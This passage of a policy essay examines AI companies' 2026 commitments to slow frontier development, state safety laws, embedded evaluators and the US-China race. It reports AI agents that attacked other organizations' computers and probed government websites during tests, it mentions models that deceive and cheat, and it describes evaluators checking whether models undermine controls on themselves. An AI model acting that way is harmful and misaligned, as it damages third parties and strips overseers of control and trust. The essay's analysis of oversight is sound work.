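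The agreement therefore makes it hard for OpenAI to remove its overseers, but it can't guarantee that they will want to slow down. A competitor can be fairly sure that the committee will continue to exist, but has much less reason to believe that the committee would give up OpenAI's lead.

### Laws that hold companies to what they publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy for managing catastrophic risks and makes it illegal for them to break it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 adds outside audits, which should make violations easier to find.

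These fines are far too small to serve as the deposit in the earlier examples. If a company could gain $100 million by breaking its framework, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it was sure to be caught. A public finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because breaking a promise carries a penalty and rewriting it carries almost none, a company that expects to be punished has a reason to promise less.

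OpenAI seems to have responded in this way. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It covers AI that manipulates public opinion, a risk OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. But Not For Private Gain points out that the new document leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level, applies mostly to models released to the public, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice.

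OpenAI could have made its promise to stop legally enforceable in California, but it didn't. The reason may be innocent, because lawyers usually advise companies to promise regulators no more than the law requires. Even so, a competitor deciding how far to trust the promise should give this decision more weight than the wording of the voluntary framework.

All of these constraints depend on American courts and officials, and Congress could override the state laws if it wanted American companies to develop AI faster.

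Amodei now thinks such laws are too weak. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic supported all three to make AI development more transparent, and that the risks now justify binding rules. He proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block the release of a model that fails.

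This fits the change Anthropic made in February, since a company that won't stop alone may still accept a rule that also stops its competitors. It also passes the test suggested earlier of whether executives who warn of catastrophe accept checks on themselves. But a power to block releases wouldn't stop a company from training a more capable model and using it internally, which Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause.

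## The offers to slow down made in 2026 and the rivals' answers

Most of the companies' earlier promises were about what each would do alone. In 2026 some of their leaders began to argue that the whole industry should slow down, and Anthropic offered to take one step first. Its rivals' answers are some evidence of whether companies match a front-runner's offer.

### Asking for the option to slow down

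In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they wanted the ability to slow down later and weren't asking anyone to do so yet. The employees wrote that competition pressed every company and country not to slow down alone.

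Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. By one early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

If the race is a stag hunt, a letter like this can help, because each company learns that senior people at its competitors would also like an agreement. But signing it required almost no sacrifice from a company, so it proved little. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, which gave competitors little reason to expect anyone to go first.

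Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories had played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that people would immediately close a bridge over a disagreement like that about its safety. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were.

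### Pauses after the accidents

That summer both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents had attacked other organizations' computers during tests. Each then paused some of its work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI in September, after the company disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

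| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | training meant to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | its largest planned frontier training run | until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | external cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | until it was confident in additional safeguards |

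Competitors had to take the companies' word for these pauses, because neither company yet had embedded evaluators to confirm them. OpenAI would also decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to end the September pause.

The pauses show that a front-runner will sometimes stop work when its own systems frighten it, even if a competitor is close behind. But they are poor evidence about offers to slow down, because neither company asked its rivals for anything in return, and each was dealing with a fault it had found in its own work. A rival that had found no such fault had no particular reason to pause too.

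### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

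Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thinks they made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on alignment.

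His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

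Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever others did. The second step needs the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei wanted a waiver that would allow such an agreement.

For the third step he described four levels of agreement with China. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is the speed limit on self-improvement modeled on SALT, and the highest is a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as calling an agreement to pause "unlikely". Starting at the lowest level would let the two governments first agree on something both already want, as Washington and Moscow did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the lower levels would do little to slow AI down.

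The step Anthropic took alone doesn't slow anything either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps only firms that already have a reason to pace themselves. Anthropic offered to let others watch it, but competitors still had to guess whether it would give up part of its lead.

### Who matched the offer

Sam Altman replied the same day, agreeing with Amodei about pacing and promising that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the essay. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

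President Trump rejected the idea within a day or two. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that an editorial in China's state-backed Global Times was also hostile, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI and shutting the country out of global decisions about the technology.

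Both governments then did slightly more than these answers suggested. On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which companies would strengthen their internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. After Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to regular talks.

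| Who | Answer to the essay | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | agreed | embedded evaluators with access like an employee's; the accord |
| Musk, xAI | agreed | the accord |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | agreed | the accord, through Google |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | saw no need for a general slowdown | the accord |
| Trump | refused to slow down | the accord, and a hotline and dialogue with China |
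| Chinese state media | called it a plan to hold back China | nothing, though the Chinese government agreed to the dialogue |

Only OpenAI promised to match what Anthropic had done. Everything in the last column concerns inspection or communication, and none of it limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The accord did bring in companies whose leaders had offered only words or had disagreed, but they may have joined more because the president invited them than because of Amodei's example.

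### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic began to keep its promise in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It said it couldn't share everything publicly because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

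CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the negotiations were difficult and that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

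OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations. The largest team whose terms are public comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
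|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people |
| Duration | continuing | four months |
| Access | roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for four set questions |
| What the company can remove | narrowly defined passages, but not the findings | confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
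| What the evaluator can do about it | question the removals in public | explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices reviewing the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and plans to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

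Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He feared that OpenAI was backing away from that stronger promise, although the company has called the agreements a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI expects further embedded work in the longer term.

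By December Mowshowitz thought neither company was giving evaluators the full access an employee has, and attributed this to the companies' intellectual property, which gives even a company with nothing to be ashamed of a reason to limit openness. That seems right, and it affects whether a rival can rely on the reports. Anthropic lists computing power and training among the things it considers commercially sensitive, and a competitor would most want to know about those if the two had agreed to slow down.

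METR now works inside both companies, but it can't yet tell each of them whether the other is keeping to an agreement. Its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, and none of OpenAI's four agreements is meant to measure how fast its models are improving. OpenAI later published figures on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Publishing such figures regularly might help outsiders notice a sudden acceleration, though OpenAI would produce them itself.

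Within two months, Anthropic's offer produced a real but smaller response from its main rival, OpenAI. That is more than someone who thinks the race is unstoppable would have predicted, because nobody could have forced OpenAI to admit evaluators. But it is far from a slowdown, and OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had signed the accord, and California was suing it over its safety record that same month.

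### The November proposals

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. Until it does, a rival must allow that Anthropic may revise those steps, as it revised its earlier promise to pause.

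He also explained how he expects one company's restraint to spread. When somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top", as he calls it, gives competitors a selfish reason to copy a leader without any promise, although it should work best for practices that require little sacrifice. A competitor might admit evaluators to win over a few good researchers, but it is less likely to give up six months of progress for them.

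Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has therefore drawn others into both a race towards safety and a race towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the safest companies fall far short of what is needed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can set an example too.

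Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed laws but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. A company could write a risk report that met every requirement and revealed little. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy, much as OpenAI does. Audits wouldn't bind such a company either unless somebody could act on a bad result, and he wants Anthropic to explain who would have that power.

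The two men also disagree about stopping. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Rivals could learn from the answer how much verification might achieve. If Amodei would accept such a pause, his main obstacle is distrust, which verification can reduce. If he wouldn't, better verification could support a slower pace but wouldn't persuade him to stop.

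### Slowing down and staying ahead

Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar). He backs limits on China's access to advanced chips, stronger protection against theft, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between slowing down and preserving the lead.

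For an American company concerned only with safety, the two aims are compatible, because a wider lead gives it more time for safety work. They conflict when the same plan also has to serve as an offer to China. A Chinese official would see a country proposing talks on restraint while trying to put China further behind. Tirpitz saw Churchill's naval holiday in roughly the same way.

The newspaper's column points out that in Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of losing control of AI, not when it runs short of chips. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident information with Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also thinks Amodei asserts more than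 he demonstrates about the danger of a Chinese lead, since a slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military domination.

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing could give developers the time they need without sacrificing the American lead. The estimates in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* can help test this claim. They put Chinese companies six or seven months behind, but 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

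Suppose American companies work at half speed for two years, delaying the frontier by one year. If Chinese companies keep advancing at the old American pace, they catch up after 12 to 14 months. If they lose the benefit of following as they get closer, the larger estimate is the better guide to the real lead, and one or two months of it would remain after the two years. The "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for would therefore use up nearly all of the lead or exceed it, unless China slowed down too.

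That arithmetic is cruder and less optimistic than ChinaTalk's analysis. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. China is also short of chips. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would cut a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. It also considers a rule making companies wait longer to release finished models. This might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies.

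If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down for some time without China's agreement, so Beijing's distrust of the offer wouldn't matter much. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, which may be harder to get if the United States pursues the widest possible lead in the meantime.

### A plan that suits its author

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay, and The New Indian Express reports an expected valuation of more than two trillion dollars. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing, while others suspected an attempt to use regulation against competitors. The column cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

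A general slowdown would suit a company near the front, so Anthropic's use of evaluators is better evidence of Amodei's motives than his support for a slowdown. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and a damaging report could be very expensive for a company about to sell shares. But Anthropic chose its evaluators, and investors may pay more for a company with a reputation for safety.

Some critics object that no company should decide how fast AI develops, whatever its motives. Amodei largely agrees. He writes that society must have a say, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that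 companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime.

This leaves him dependent on a government whose president has refused to slow down. Without the antitrust waiver, companies can agree on how to test their models, but agreeing to limit progress would be risky. State governments can act against a company without the president's consent. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety.
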